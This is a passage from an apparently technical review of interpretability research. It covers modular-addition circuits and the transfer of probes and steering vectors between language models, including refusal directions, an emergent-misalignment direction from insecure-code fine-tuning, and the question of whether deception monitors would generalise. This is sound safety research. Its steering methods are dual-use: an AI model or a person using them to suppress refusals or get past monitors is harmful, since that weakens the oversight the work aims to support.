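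Four more networks, which differed only in their random seeds, used the same algorithm with different sets of frequencies: {2, 9, 19, 31}, {40, 44, 53}, {31, 45, 49, 52} and {17, 32, 42, 51}. Across the ten pairs among the five networks, there are three shared frequencies, close to the 2.8 we would expect if every network had drawn its frequencies at random from the 56.

A symmetry of the task explains why. If we multiply every number by the same nonzero d, every sum stays correct, because a + b = c implies da + db = dc. But this relabelling turns a wave of frequency k into one of frequency dk. Random starting weights and a random choice of training pairs don't favour any labelling, so when p is prime, every frequency is equally likely. The argument fails when p is 12, for example, because frequency 6 only distinguishes odd numbers from even ones and so isn't interchangeable with the other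 frequencies.

### A change of architecture

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested whether a different architecture would lead to the same algorithm. With p = 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with one that had constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight. The algorithm described above, which they named the Clock, has to multiply values from a by values from b, which ordinary attention can do but constant attention cannot.

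They proposed that the constant-attention model uses another algorithm, the Pizza, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. In the example with p = 5, the average of the points at 144° and 288° lies inside the circle at 216°, which is half of 432°. The network then has to double this angle. It can do so roughly with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and its ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) can easily compute absolute values. The resulting score is

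|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are. In the example it is 0.309, so the correct answer scores 0.309 instead of 1, which is still higher than the other answers' scores. But when a and b lie almost opposite each other, their average is close to the centre of the circle and all the scores are close to zero, so the network needs other frequencies to compensate.

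Zhong and colleagues measured two consequences of the difference. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between an output's gradients with respect to the vectors for a and b. It was 0.99 in the constant-attention model and 0.33 in the standard one. Distance irrelevance is how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to how much it varies overall. A low value, which the Pizza formula predicts, means that a − b largely determines the score. It was 0.17 in the constant-attention model and 0.85 in the standard one. When they kept one circle of the constant-attention model's embedding at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%.

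They then varied the architecture gradually by mixing constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Their experiment measured a scope condition, namely how much an architecture can change before the network learns a different algorithm.

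This comparison excluded many networks. Among transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer had embeddings that counted as circular, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their strict test required the four largest principal components of the embedding to match pure waves almost perfectly. Principal components can mix the frequencies of two circles of similar size, so some of the excluded networks may also have used circles.

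### From numbers to permutations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the question to other groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which combine by doing one after the other. The paper proposed a general algorithm in which the network represents each element g by a matrix ρ(g), with ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is correct. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is a special case.

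Every finite group has a fixed list of basic matrix representations, called irreducible representations, which correspond to the frequencies in modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks without attention on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and reported that all of them used the general algorithm. But which representations the networks learned varied with the seed. In 50 runs on the group of rearrangements of five objects, the networks most often learned the one-dimensional "sign" representation and a four-dimensional one called "standard". They learned three others less often and never learned the six-dimensional one.

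For this group, no relabelling turns one representation into another, so the symmetry argument for prime p doesn't apply. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn low-dimensional representations more often, but dimension only loosely predicted which ones they learned. The networks also learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one that performs better with weights of the same size. Group theory gave a complete list of the representations a network could learn, but it did not explain why networks learned some more often than others.

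Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results supported weak universality and counted against strong universality. They distinguish the two differently from Barez and colleagues. Chughtai and colleagues define strong universality as the same features and circuits recurring, while weak universality requires only common principles.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disputed the algorithm itself. They reverse-engineered networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five or six objects, and found circuits based on subgroups. A subgroup is a smaller group contained within a larger one, such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that leave the first object in place. All 120 rearrangements of five objects sort into five sets of 24, called cosets, according to where they send the first object. A network can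 narrow down the answer by finding which coset contains the combination ab, and repeat this with other subgroups until one answer remains.

Both accounts are plausible partly because they predict some of the same measurements. The matrices of the standard representation encode where each object goes, so a neuron that responds to the destination of the first object falls, apart from a constant, in the space that Chughtai and colleagues assign to that representation. They showed that this space and the sign representation's space together explain almost all the variance in the embeddings, but a network that tracks cosets could produce the same result. To choose between the accounts, researchers have to establish how the hidden layer combines a and b. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the matrix products they were looking for accounted for only 11% of the variance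 in the relevant neurons, although removing them destroyed the network's performance.

### A shared geometry

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are alike after all, because both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that a number below 15 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. The modulus 59 is prime, so it has no such divisors, but a wave of frequency 15 repeats about every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers. A neuron that follows this wave and responds strongly to some a therefore also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. This gives roughly the remainder after division by 4, and combining several frequencies leaves only one possible answer.

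Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made a stronger claim, that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm through equivalent representations. They studied the total input that each neuron in the first hidden layer receives before its ReLU. Earlier work had found that this is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are angles that each neuron learns. They prove that if φ = ψ in every neuron, two numbers are enough to describe the inputs of all neurons with the same frequency: cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). The pairs (a, b) then fill a disc, which is the Pizza's picture. If the two angles vary independently, the description needs four numbers, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

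Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed the Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the group of neurons they examined, and the model formed a disc, just as the Pizza model did. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded the pair (a, b) to which each neuron responded most strongly. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the results for ordinary and constant attention differed by only 0.02 to 0.03. Both differed by 0.17 to 0.21 from the results for a network without attention that received the two vectors side by side. That network formed a torus. Since a linear projection of the torus gives the disc, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all four architectures they studied use one class of shapes, and that modular addition is no longer a counterexample to universality.

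Their evidence for a shared geometry in the first layer is good, but it doesn't show that the whole computation is the same. When they recalculated gradient symmetricity for their own networks, the distance between ordinary and constant attention was 0.77, so the outputs of the two architectures still respond differently to changes in their inputs. They also report that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention models contain a term of the kind multiplication produces.

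Grouping the disc with the torus also hides a difference that matters for transfer. The disc is built from sums, so the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 2) share a point on it, while on the torus they have different points. A linear probe would recover the first number from the torus, but no probe could recover it from the disc.

### Why networks use waves, and which waves they use

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise without weight decay or some other regularisation, which suggests that a preference for small weights helps produce the algorithm. Morwani and colleagues (2024) tried to derive the solution from such a preference in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. The margin is the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. A network that maximises the margin has the largest gap possible for weights of a given size.

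The example with p = 5 shows why this favours using many frequencies. If the network puts a weight of 1 on frequency 1, the margin is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. If it splits the same weight equally between the two frequencies, the correct answer still scores 1 but every wrong answer scores −0.25, so the margin rises to 1.25. For p = 113, a single frequency gives a margin of 0.0015, and all 56 together give about 1.01.

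*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) proves a result of this type for sums of k numbers modulo p in networks with one hidden layer. If the layer has at least 2²ᵏ⁻¹(p − 1)/2 neurons, each neuron uses a single frequency and the neurons together cover every frequency. For two numbers modulo 113, the minimum is 448 neurons.

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied had 512 hidden neurons but used only five frequencies. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover attention. The derivation predicts waves, and neurons that each specialise in one of them, but it doesn't explain why a trained transformer stops at three to five frequencies. The need to answer correctly doesn't explain the number either, since *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network can add correctly with any choice of nonzero frequencies.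 Architecture seems to affect the number, as Chughtai and colleagues found that transformers consistently learned fewer representations than networks without attention.

### What would carry over to another network

Suppose a researcher builds a probe for the wave cos(wa) at frequency 14 in the first of the five networks with p = 113, then tries to use it in the network whose frequencies are 40, 44 and 53. If the second network's embedding contains only those three frequencies, neither a linear map between the networks nor a newly trained linear probe can recover the wave, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs. But a Fourier transform of the weights finds the frequencies of both networks, and Nanda and colleagues used it on all five. This method carries over because it depends only on the family of solutions, which the networks share.

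Similarity scores would mislead here. CKA between these two embeddings would be 0, since no coordinate in one correlates with any coordinate in the other, even though both networks use the same algorithm. A Clock network and a Pizza network with the same frequencies could have identical embeddings and a CKA of 1, yet process them differently. Whether two networks count as alike therefore depends on the level at which a researcher describes them, and the right level is the one the safety result depends on.

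The method needs adjusting when the task changes. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines transformers that multiply modulo p instead of adding. Earlier researchers had applied the usual Fourier transform, found that the networks used nearly every frequency, and suspected a different and less interpretable algorithm. The paper shows that a transform suited to multiplication reveals only a few frequencies. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 from 2⁰ to 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Since 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², their product is 2⁵. The powers repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ equals 2¹, and the answer is 2. The network turns multiplication into addition in this way and then uses rotations, as it would for modular addition. A researcher who applied the usual transform without understanding why it worked for addition would have missed this structure.

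The choice of level also matters in larger networks. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. On the full ImageNet dataset, more resistant models had more similar representations, but their predictions matched less often. The differences arose in the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike. A result about these models' representations might therefore transfer where a result about their behaviour would not.

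### How far the case extends

Modular addition is an unusually easy case to explain. With p = 59 there are only 3,481 inputs, so researchers can check a claim on every one of them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the network doubles the angle by checking its outputs for all inputs, but did not work out how it does so. Nobody can check every input to a language model. Even for modular addition, Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse a one-layer network, and specialists with full access to the weights of such small networks reached conflicting conclusions about the algorithm.

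Modular addition also has an exact answer and few known ways to compute it. Mathematicians had worked out the possible frequencies and representations long before anyone trained these networks, so researchers knew what to look for. There is no comparable list of the ways a network could represent honesty or deception. If many quite different representations would serve a language model equally well, knowing its task would narrow the possibilities much less than it does for modular addition.

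## Carrying probes and steering directions from one model to another

Researchers can test directly whether two language models represent a concept such as refusal in corresponding ways. They build a probe or steering vector in one model (the source), move it to another (the target) through a learned map, and check whether it still works. A probe or vector moved this way is a carried tool.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this with eleven chat models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral). Each model served as a source for the other ten, which makes 110 ordered pairs.

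### The map, the tools and the measure

For each pair of models, Armstrong and colleagues ran the same prompts through both and recorded the residual stream at the last token, usually halfway or three-quarters of the way through the layers. They scaled every vector to length 1, then used ridge regression to fit a map, made up of a matrix and a constant, from the source's vectors to the target's. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large matrix entries, which keeps the map from fitting noise. The prompts had no labels marking requests as harmful or answers as correct.

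They carried three tools, each of them a difference between average activations:

- The refusal direction is the average over 128 harmful instructions minus the average over 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations should make the model refuse harmless requests.
- The correctness direction comes from 50 labelled multiple-choice questions. It is the activation for the right answer minus the average for the wrong ones, and it picks whichever candidate answer scores highest along it.
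- The sentiment probe is the average over 50 positive reviews minus the average over 50 negative ones.

For the first two tools, they measured recovery, the share of the effect of the target's own tool that the carried tool reproduces:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

Here E is the refusal rate on harmless prompts or the accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and E₀ is its value without the tool. Without the correctness direction, a model's answer is the candidate whose words have the highest average log probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this method gave Gemma-2-27B an accuracy of 64%, and the model's own correctness direction raised it to 89%. A carried direction that reached 86% would have a recovery of (86 − 64)/(89 − 64) = 88%. Recovery is negative if the carried direction lowers accuracy, so one that did no better than guessing among four answers, which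 is right 25% of the time, would have a recovery of −156%.

If the target's own tool barely works, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little, so Armstrong and colleagues left out such targets. For refusal, they left out Mistral-7B, for instance, because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with. The refusal results therefore cover ten targets and 100 pairs, and the ARC results cover nine targets. For sentiment, where one model's own probe was weak, they reported plain accuracy instead of the ratio.

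### How much carried over

The results depended heavily on which prompts Armstrong and colleagues used to fit the map. They used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains for the general map, then added unlabelled prompts of the kind each tool operates on: harmful and harmless instructions for refusal, questions with candidate answers for correctness, and reviews for sentiment. The table also includes results on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

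| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal, recovery | ARC, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and prompts from the tool's region | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
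| General questions, carrying a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The carried sentiment probe matched the target model's own probe, which had an average accuracy of 89.5%, once the data used to fit the map included reviews. A map fitted only on 600 school mathematics problems transferred almost nothing. Random directions had almost no effect on refusal, so the carried refusal direction's effect was not just a result of disturbing the target model.

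The 102% recovery was measured at a single steering strength per target, the lowest one tested at which the target's own direction made it refuse at least half of the harmless prompts. It doesn't mean that carried directions are better than the target's own. When Armstrong and colleagues compared the directions over the whole range of strengths in one run, recovery was 95%.

Refusal required few extra prompts. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the general questions brought average recovery to 102%. Of the 500 runs, 97% recovered at least 80%, and the worst recovered 44%. Correctness on ARC improved more slowly, from 16% with no added questions to 43% with ten per dataset and 88% with 200.

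Once the map included the right prompts, the family and size of the models made little difference to refusal. Directions from Llama-3.2-1B steered Llama-3.1-70B with a recovery of 101%, and directions from the 70B model steered the 1B model with a recovery of 96%. Source size mattered more on ARC, where recovery ranged from −25% to 89% for the two smallest source models and was at least 86% for every larger one. Armstrong and colleagues also carried the two reading tools between chat models and base models in a single run. Average recovery was 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC.

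The 110 pairs come from only eleven models, so they aren't 110 independent tests. Armstrong and colleagues accounted for this by resampling models instead of pairs, which made their confidence intervals two to three times wider. With the general map, the interval is 37% to 70% for refusal and −23% to 46% for ARC. The improvement from adding the right prompts is still clear for refusal.

Carrying a tool from one model to another doesn't always save work. A researcher who has 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts can build a direction in the target itself by subtracting one set's average from the other's. This direction recovered 97%, against 103% for the carried one in the same runs. Carrying the reading tools saves more work because the map needs no labels. Without labels, the best direction Armstrong and colleagues could build in the target for ARC did worse than using none. The carried direction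 was about as good as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target, and a researcher with 50 would do better to build a new one there.

### Why the map's prompts matter

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results by coverage, the extent to which the data used to fit the map span the directions the tool uses. Suppose an activation x in the source model corresponds to y = Ax + b in the target, plus random noise. If the source's tool is a difference between two average activations, δ, then the target's own tool is on average Aδ, because b cancels in the subtraction. A perfect map would therefore turn δ into Aδ.

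Ridge regression recovers A well only along directions in which the map's prompts vary. To see this, describe the source's activations by perpendicular axes along which they vary independently, and let sᵢ be the total squared variation along axis i. With a penalty of λ, the fitted map keeps a fraction

kᵢ = sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ)

of whatever lies along that axis. If sᵢ is 99 times λ, the map keeps 99%. If the prompts never vary along the axis, sᵢ is zero and the map discards that part of the tool.

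If aᵢ is the tool's component along axis i, the coverage score is the length of the part that survives divided by the length of the whole tool:

c = √(Σᵢ kᵢ²aᵢ²) / √(Σᵢ aᵢ²)

The lost part has components (1 − kᵢ)aᵢ. Since each kᵢ lies between 0 and 1, kᵢ² + (1 − kᵢ)² is at most 1. The squared lengths of the surviving and lost parts therefore add up to at most ‖δ‖², so the lost part has length at most ‖δ‖√(1 − c²).

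The matrix A can stretch this lost part by at most ‖A‖, the most that it stretches any vector. The carried tool therefore misses the target's own tool, Aδ, by at most ‖A‖‖δ‖√(1 − c²). Dividing by the length of Aδ limits the sine of the angle θ between them:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖Aδ‖

The factor κ is at least 1. It equals 1 if A stretches the tool as much as any other direction, and is large if A shrinks the tool relative to other directions.

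Suppose a tool has two components, 0.8 and 0.6, and A leaves every vector unchanged, so κ = 1. If the map keeps 99% of the first component and none of the second, the carried tool is (0.792, 0), which is 36.9° from the original. Its coverage is 0.792, and the formula gives an upper limit of 37.6° for the angle. If the researcher adds prompts that vary as much along the second axis as along the first, the map keeps 99% of both components and the angle falls to zero, but the limit falls only to 8.1°. The limit can therefore be well above the actual error.

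In the experiments, adding harmful and harmless instructions raised average coverage for the refusal direction from 0.88 to 0.995. When κ is 1, its smallest and most favourable value, this lowers the largest possible angle from 28.4° to 5.7°. For ARC, the general map had a coverage of 0.58, which allows an angle of up to 54.5° at the same κ. If κ is 2, a coverage of 0.88 allows up to 72°, and a coverage of 0.58 sets no limit.

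The angle does not directly predict behaviour either. A direction 28.4° from the target's own has 88% of its length along the target's direction, yet refusal recovery with the general map was only 54%. This could be because κ is well above 1, because the correspondence isn't quite linear, or because refusal falls sharply when steering is slightly weaker.

The ARC result also shows that training the map on text about the same topic is not enough to cover what a direction measures. The general questions already included 600 from ARC, but without answers. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, so the map had hardly any training data on the differences that the direction measures.

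### What coverage predicts

Coverage and recovery rose together across more than 16,000 runs. Their rank correlation was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA, 0.67 for refusal and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Since coverage can be calculated without labels from the target model, a researcher could use it to spot an unsuitable map before relying on a probe or steering direction carried over with it.

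However, most of this relationship comes from differences between maps. With the general map alone, coverage had almost no correlation with refusal recovery across pairs of models (−0.05), even though average recovery ranged from 12% for one target model to 81% for another. Coverage can therefore help a researcher choose prompts, but it is little help in predicting which models correspond well.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a second measure for choosing the source model. They replaced the target model's activations on general prompts with the map's predictions and recorded how much the next-token probabilities changed. Choosing the source that caused the smallest change raised refusal recovery with the general map from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source for each target with hindsight would have raised it to 80%.

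The coverage result explains transfer conditionally. If two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, and the map's data cover the tool, the carried tool will point in nearly the same direction as the target's own. The result assumes that the matrix A exists. Training on similar text, solving the same tasks or sharing an architecture could each produce such a matrix, and the experiments don't distinguish between these causes. In terms of the four-premise argument, the experiments are good evidence that these models share a structure and that steering toward refusal works through it. They don't identify a cause that would let researchers predict whether the next model will share that structure.

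Armstrong and colleagues tested the linearity assumption on existing models. Halfway through the models' layers, a linear map fitted on all nine question domains explained 47% of the variance in new activations from those domains, and a more flexible nonlinear map explained only about 5 percentage points more. The correspondence is therefore roughly linear within the domains used to fit the map, though about half the variance remains unexplained. When they fitted the map without one domain and tested it on that domain, its predictions were worse than simply using the domain's average activation.

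This is a serious limitation for a tool such as a deception probe. To fit a map that covers deception, researchers need prompts that produce the relevant internal differences in both models. They can write prompts that invite lies, but the deception they worry about most may occur in situations they haven't thought of. They also have to run the target model and record its activations, so they can't fit a map to a model that doesn't exist yet.

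### When carried directions did less well

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Syed fine-tuned four small chat models from different families on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards the models often put code into answers to unrelated questions. This is a symptom of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes much broader misbehaviour. Syed measured the misbehaviour by counting such answers among 115 responses.

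The misalignment direction was the average last-layer activation of the fine-tuned model minus that of the original model. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51. Syed used ridge regression to carry the directions between models. In six of the twelve ordered pairs, the carried direction reduced the count by 13 to 46. But in all six, a random direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction. Syed doesn't give exact figures for the random directions, but describes their effects as comparable.

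The carried directions' effect on behaviour is therefore not good evidence that the models share a misalignment direction. It also isn't good evidence that they don't, because Syed's experiment differed from that of Armstrong and colleagues in at least three ways that could have hidden a shared direction:

- The vectors may have been too long. Random directions changed at most 2 of the 115 responses when Syed matched them to a model's own direction, for the same three models that later responded to carried directions. The most likely reason that random directions worked in the later tests is that they were longer. Syed's equations have no step that rescales a carried vector to the length of the target's own, and a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model.
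- The map may have had poor coverage. Syed fitted it only on activations from the original models, before the insecure-code training. Those activations may vary little along the direction in which the training moved them.
- The last layer may be a poor place to carry a direction. The maps that Armstrong and colleagues fitted explained 62% of the variance a quarter of the way through the models, but only 34% at the last layer.

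Researchers could learn more about which of these matters by refitting Syed's map with activations from the fine-tuned models and by repeating the test at a middle layer with vectors of a fixed length.

In Syed's experiment, carried directions worked better for reading activations than for steering. In eleven of the twelve pairs, they distinguished fine-tuned from original activations with 72% to 93% accuracy, although two of these results had very wide confidence intervals. Accuracy was 23% in the twelfth pair.

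Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering more carefully, using three chat models and the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment. They chose steering strengths so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that longer vectors had no advantage. Probes carried over from another model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes, while carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own directions. Steering kept less than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons.

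Probes tended to carry over better than steering directions, but the difference is not settled. Sadeghi and Becker set criteria in advance for whether a concept was shared for reading, for steering or for both, and nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive. The probes also had close to perfect scores, which makes losses look smaller. On a scale without that ceiling, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of their original performance and were still ahead of steering in nine comparisons.

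Their maps used only neutral text. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance on such text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Some of the loss in steering may therefore come from the maps' poor coverage of those subjects, as poor coverage caused some of the loss with the general map of Armstrong and colleagues. It is still unknown whether a better map would let steering transfer as well as probing.

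*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that steering directions carried better from a larger Gemma-2 model to a smaller one for languages that are more common in web text. For Bulgarian and English, the smaller model's own direction succeeded 31% of the time, but the one carried from the larger model succeeded only 1% of the time. For Czech and English, the figures were 42% and 2%. One reason may be that a map fitted on ordinary web text would have little data on languages like Bulgarian, but the two models might also represent rare languages less alike.

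Oozeer and colleagues (2025) had more success with models of up to 3 billion parameters. According to Armstrong and colleagues, they transferred steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors between models, using linear and nonlinear maps trained on data from each task. The coverage account predicts this success, because the maps were trained on the tool's own region.

Agarwal (2026) tested translated concept directions on all 20 ordered pairs of five models and counted how often steering had an effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that the translated directions succeeded in 71.0% of cases and the target's own directions in 68.0%, against a baseline of 65.7%. The advantage of the translated directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The target's own directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, so there was hardly any effect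 to carry over. Recovery calculated from these figures would be 230%, which illustrates why Armstrong and colleagues left out targets whose own tools barely worked.

Agarwal also found that carried steering directions worked less well in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues did not find this for refusal. Their two smallest target models recovered 97% and 102% when the map included the right prompts. Refusal may be easier to carry than the concepts Agarwal tested, or Agarwal's maps may have covered those concepts less well.

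### Similar representations and different processing

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that language models often represent a problem in similar ways but then process it differently. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 chat models from eight families, and repeated some of the analysis with two larger models.

They divided each model's layers at what they call the decision point, the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models take in a prompt should carry over to other models, but findings about how they reason toward an answer probably won't.

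Other measurements make the drop hard to interpret. In a separate comparison, Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which they do not reconcile with the 0.274. Armstrong and colleagues also measured CKA between pairs of chat models, including many of the models Usama and Chang used, and found 0.85 near the end of the network and 0.76 at the last layer. The two groups used different prompts and may have scaled the activations differently, which matters because CKA is sensitive to a few large coordinates. Similarity probably falls in later layers, but it is unclear by how much.

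The high score before the decision point is also weak evidence of learned similarity. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models, whose weights were still random, compared with 0.612 between trained models. Neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). An untrained transformer still mixes together the tokens of a prompt, so prompts that share many words may end up close together in any such network. Gröger and colleagues saw a related effect when they compared random networks on the same inputs.

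Usama and Chang infer that models start out similar and that training drives them apart. This may be true of how the models arrange prompts overall, but it doesn't show that trained models share less of what a safety tool needs. An untrained network doesn't refuse anything, so it has no refusal direction to transfer, however high its CKA with another network. Two trained models could differ in most of their activations and still share a refusal direction.

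Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models must resemble each other, whereas there are many ways to reason about science or common sense. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs its own test. In any case, similarity between models is not a sign that they have found the right answer.

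### Shared information that models barely use

Usama and Chang then asked whether models share information about correctness. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then used it to predict whether a second model would. Its accuracy was 66%, only about 3 percentage points above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. It beat that baseline in 78 of 91 pairs of models, which suggests a real but weak signal. They do not explain how they applied a probe to models whose activation vectors differed in length from those it was trained on.

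Such a probe could beat the baseline without detecting anything about how a model reasons. For example, if science questions were easier than mathematics questions for most models, a probe could beat it by recognising the type of question.

To test whether the models used the information, Usama and Chang removed the directions that best predicted correctness and counted how many answers changed. In the first test, 1.5% of answers changed, but it covered only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. They repeated the test on eight models, giving each 60 to 100 problems that at least ten models had solved, and 5.5% of answers changed.

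The low rates suggest that these directions have little influence on the answers, but there could be other reasons. The models may store the same information elsewhere, so removing one copy has little effect. Most models also solved the test problems, so the answers may be unusually hard to change. Finally, information about whether a model is likely to succeed is different from the information it needs to find the answer, so the model may not use it to solve the problem.

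### Weighing the two sets of findings

Armstrong and colleagues' results conflict less with Usama and Chang's than the titles suggest, partly because the two groups use "correctness" to mean different things. Armstrong and colleagues' correctness direction compares candidate answers to the same question, while Usama and Chang's probe predicts whether a model will get a question right. A direction that compares answers could carry over well to another model even if a probe that predicts success hardly does.

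They also tested different parts of the model. Armstrong and colleagues added the refusal direction in a middle layer for nine of the ten targets, and the target's own later layers turned it into a refusal. This only requires those layers to respond to the added direction as they would to the target's own refusal direction, even if they don't resemble the source model's later layers. Low similarity between models after the decision point would therefore not prevent this kind of steering, but it would be a problem for tools that read or change the later layers and for claims about how models reason.

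The refusal result is the stronger evidence that models share a mechanism, because the transferred direction changed the target model's behaviour and random directions did not. Armstrong and colleagues used the correctness and sentiment tools only to read information from the target models, which may make little use of it. A monitor could still work on today's models. But if a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the information, further training could change or remove it without affecting performance, and the monitor might then fail unnoticed.

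Trying a probe or steering direction from one model in another gives much better evidence about transfer than similarity scores do, because it directly tests whether the tool still works. The evidence that these tools transfer is good for refusal and for reading sentiment or correct answers, provided that researchers can supply the right prompts, but it is weaker for steering other behaviours. None of these experiments transferred a deception probe, and Syed's misalignment direction, the closest to the behaviours that safety researchers most want to control, failed its control tests.

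Armstrong and colleagues, Syed, and Usama and Chang also tested only existing transformers. These models learned largely from human text by predicting the next token, so they share most of the proposed causes of convergence. The eleven models and 110 pairs are a single case if the evidence is counted by architecture.

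## Interpretability results tested on other architectures

The idea of circuits has already carried over from one architecture to another. Olah and colleagues developed it on convolutional image networks, and others later applied it to transformers. The details didn't carry over, though. Barez and colleagues point out that the usual descriptions of circuits in transformers don't apply directly to convolutional networks, which have no attention heads. Most current techniques for finding features, editing stored facts and tracing circuits come from work on transformers.

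Researchers have also run tests on newer architectures. Most of these tested methods, which should be the easiest kind of safety result to transfer because researchers fit them again for each model. A few tested claims about what models represent or how they compute.

### Steering Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three interpretability methods developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV, which carry information forward in a state of fixed size. For steering and probing, they compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer trained on the same text and, like Mamba, with about 3 billion parameters.

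To test steering, they gave both models the same chat training. They then built new difference-of-averages vectors in each model from two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. They added multiples of each vector, usually between −3 and 3, and recorded how the probability of the behaviour changed.

The largest change was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.20 in BTLM, for hallucination. For several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, steering did little or nothing. Steering for refusal was weak in the transformer too, so the poor result in Mamba is not evidence that architecture was the obstacle. Paulo and colleagues reported the best layer for each steering strength, which tends to make weak effects look larger.

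At 7 billion parameters, RWKV responded less to steering than Llama-2 did for some behaviours, but its response was steadier as the steering strength increased. The two models had different chat training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

Recurrent models can be steered through their state as well as their activations. Adding a vector built from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" to RWKV's state just before its reply made it tell a story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the activations together increased the effect only slightly, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

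### Why the tuned lens carried over

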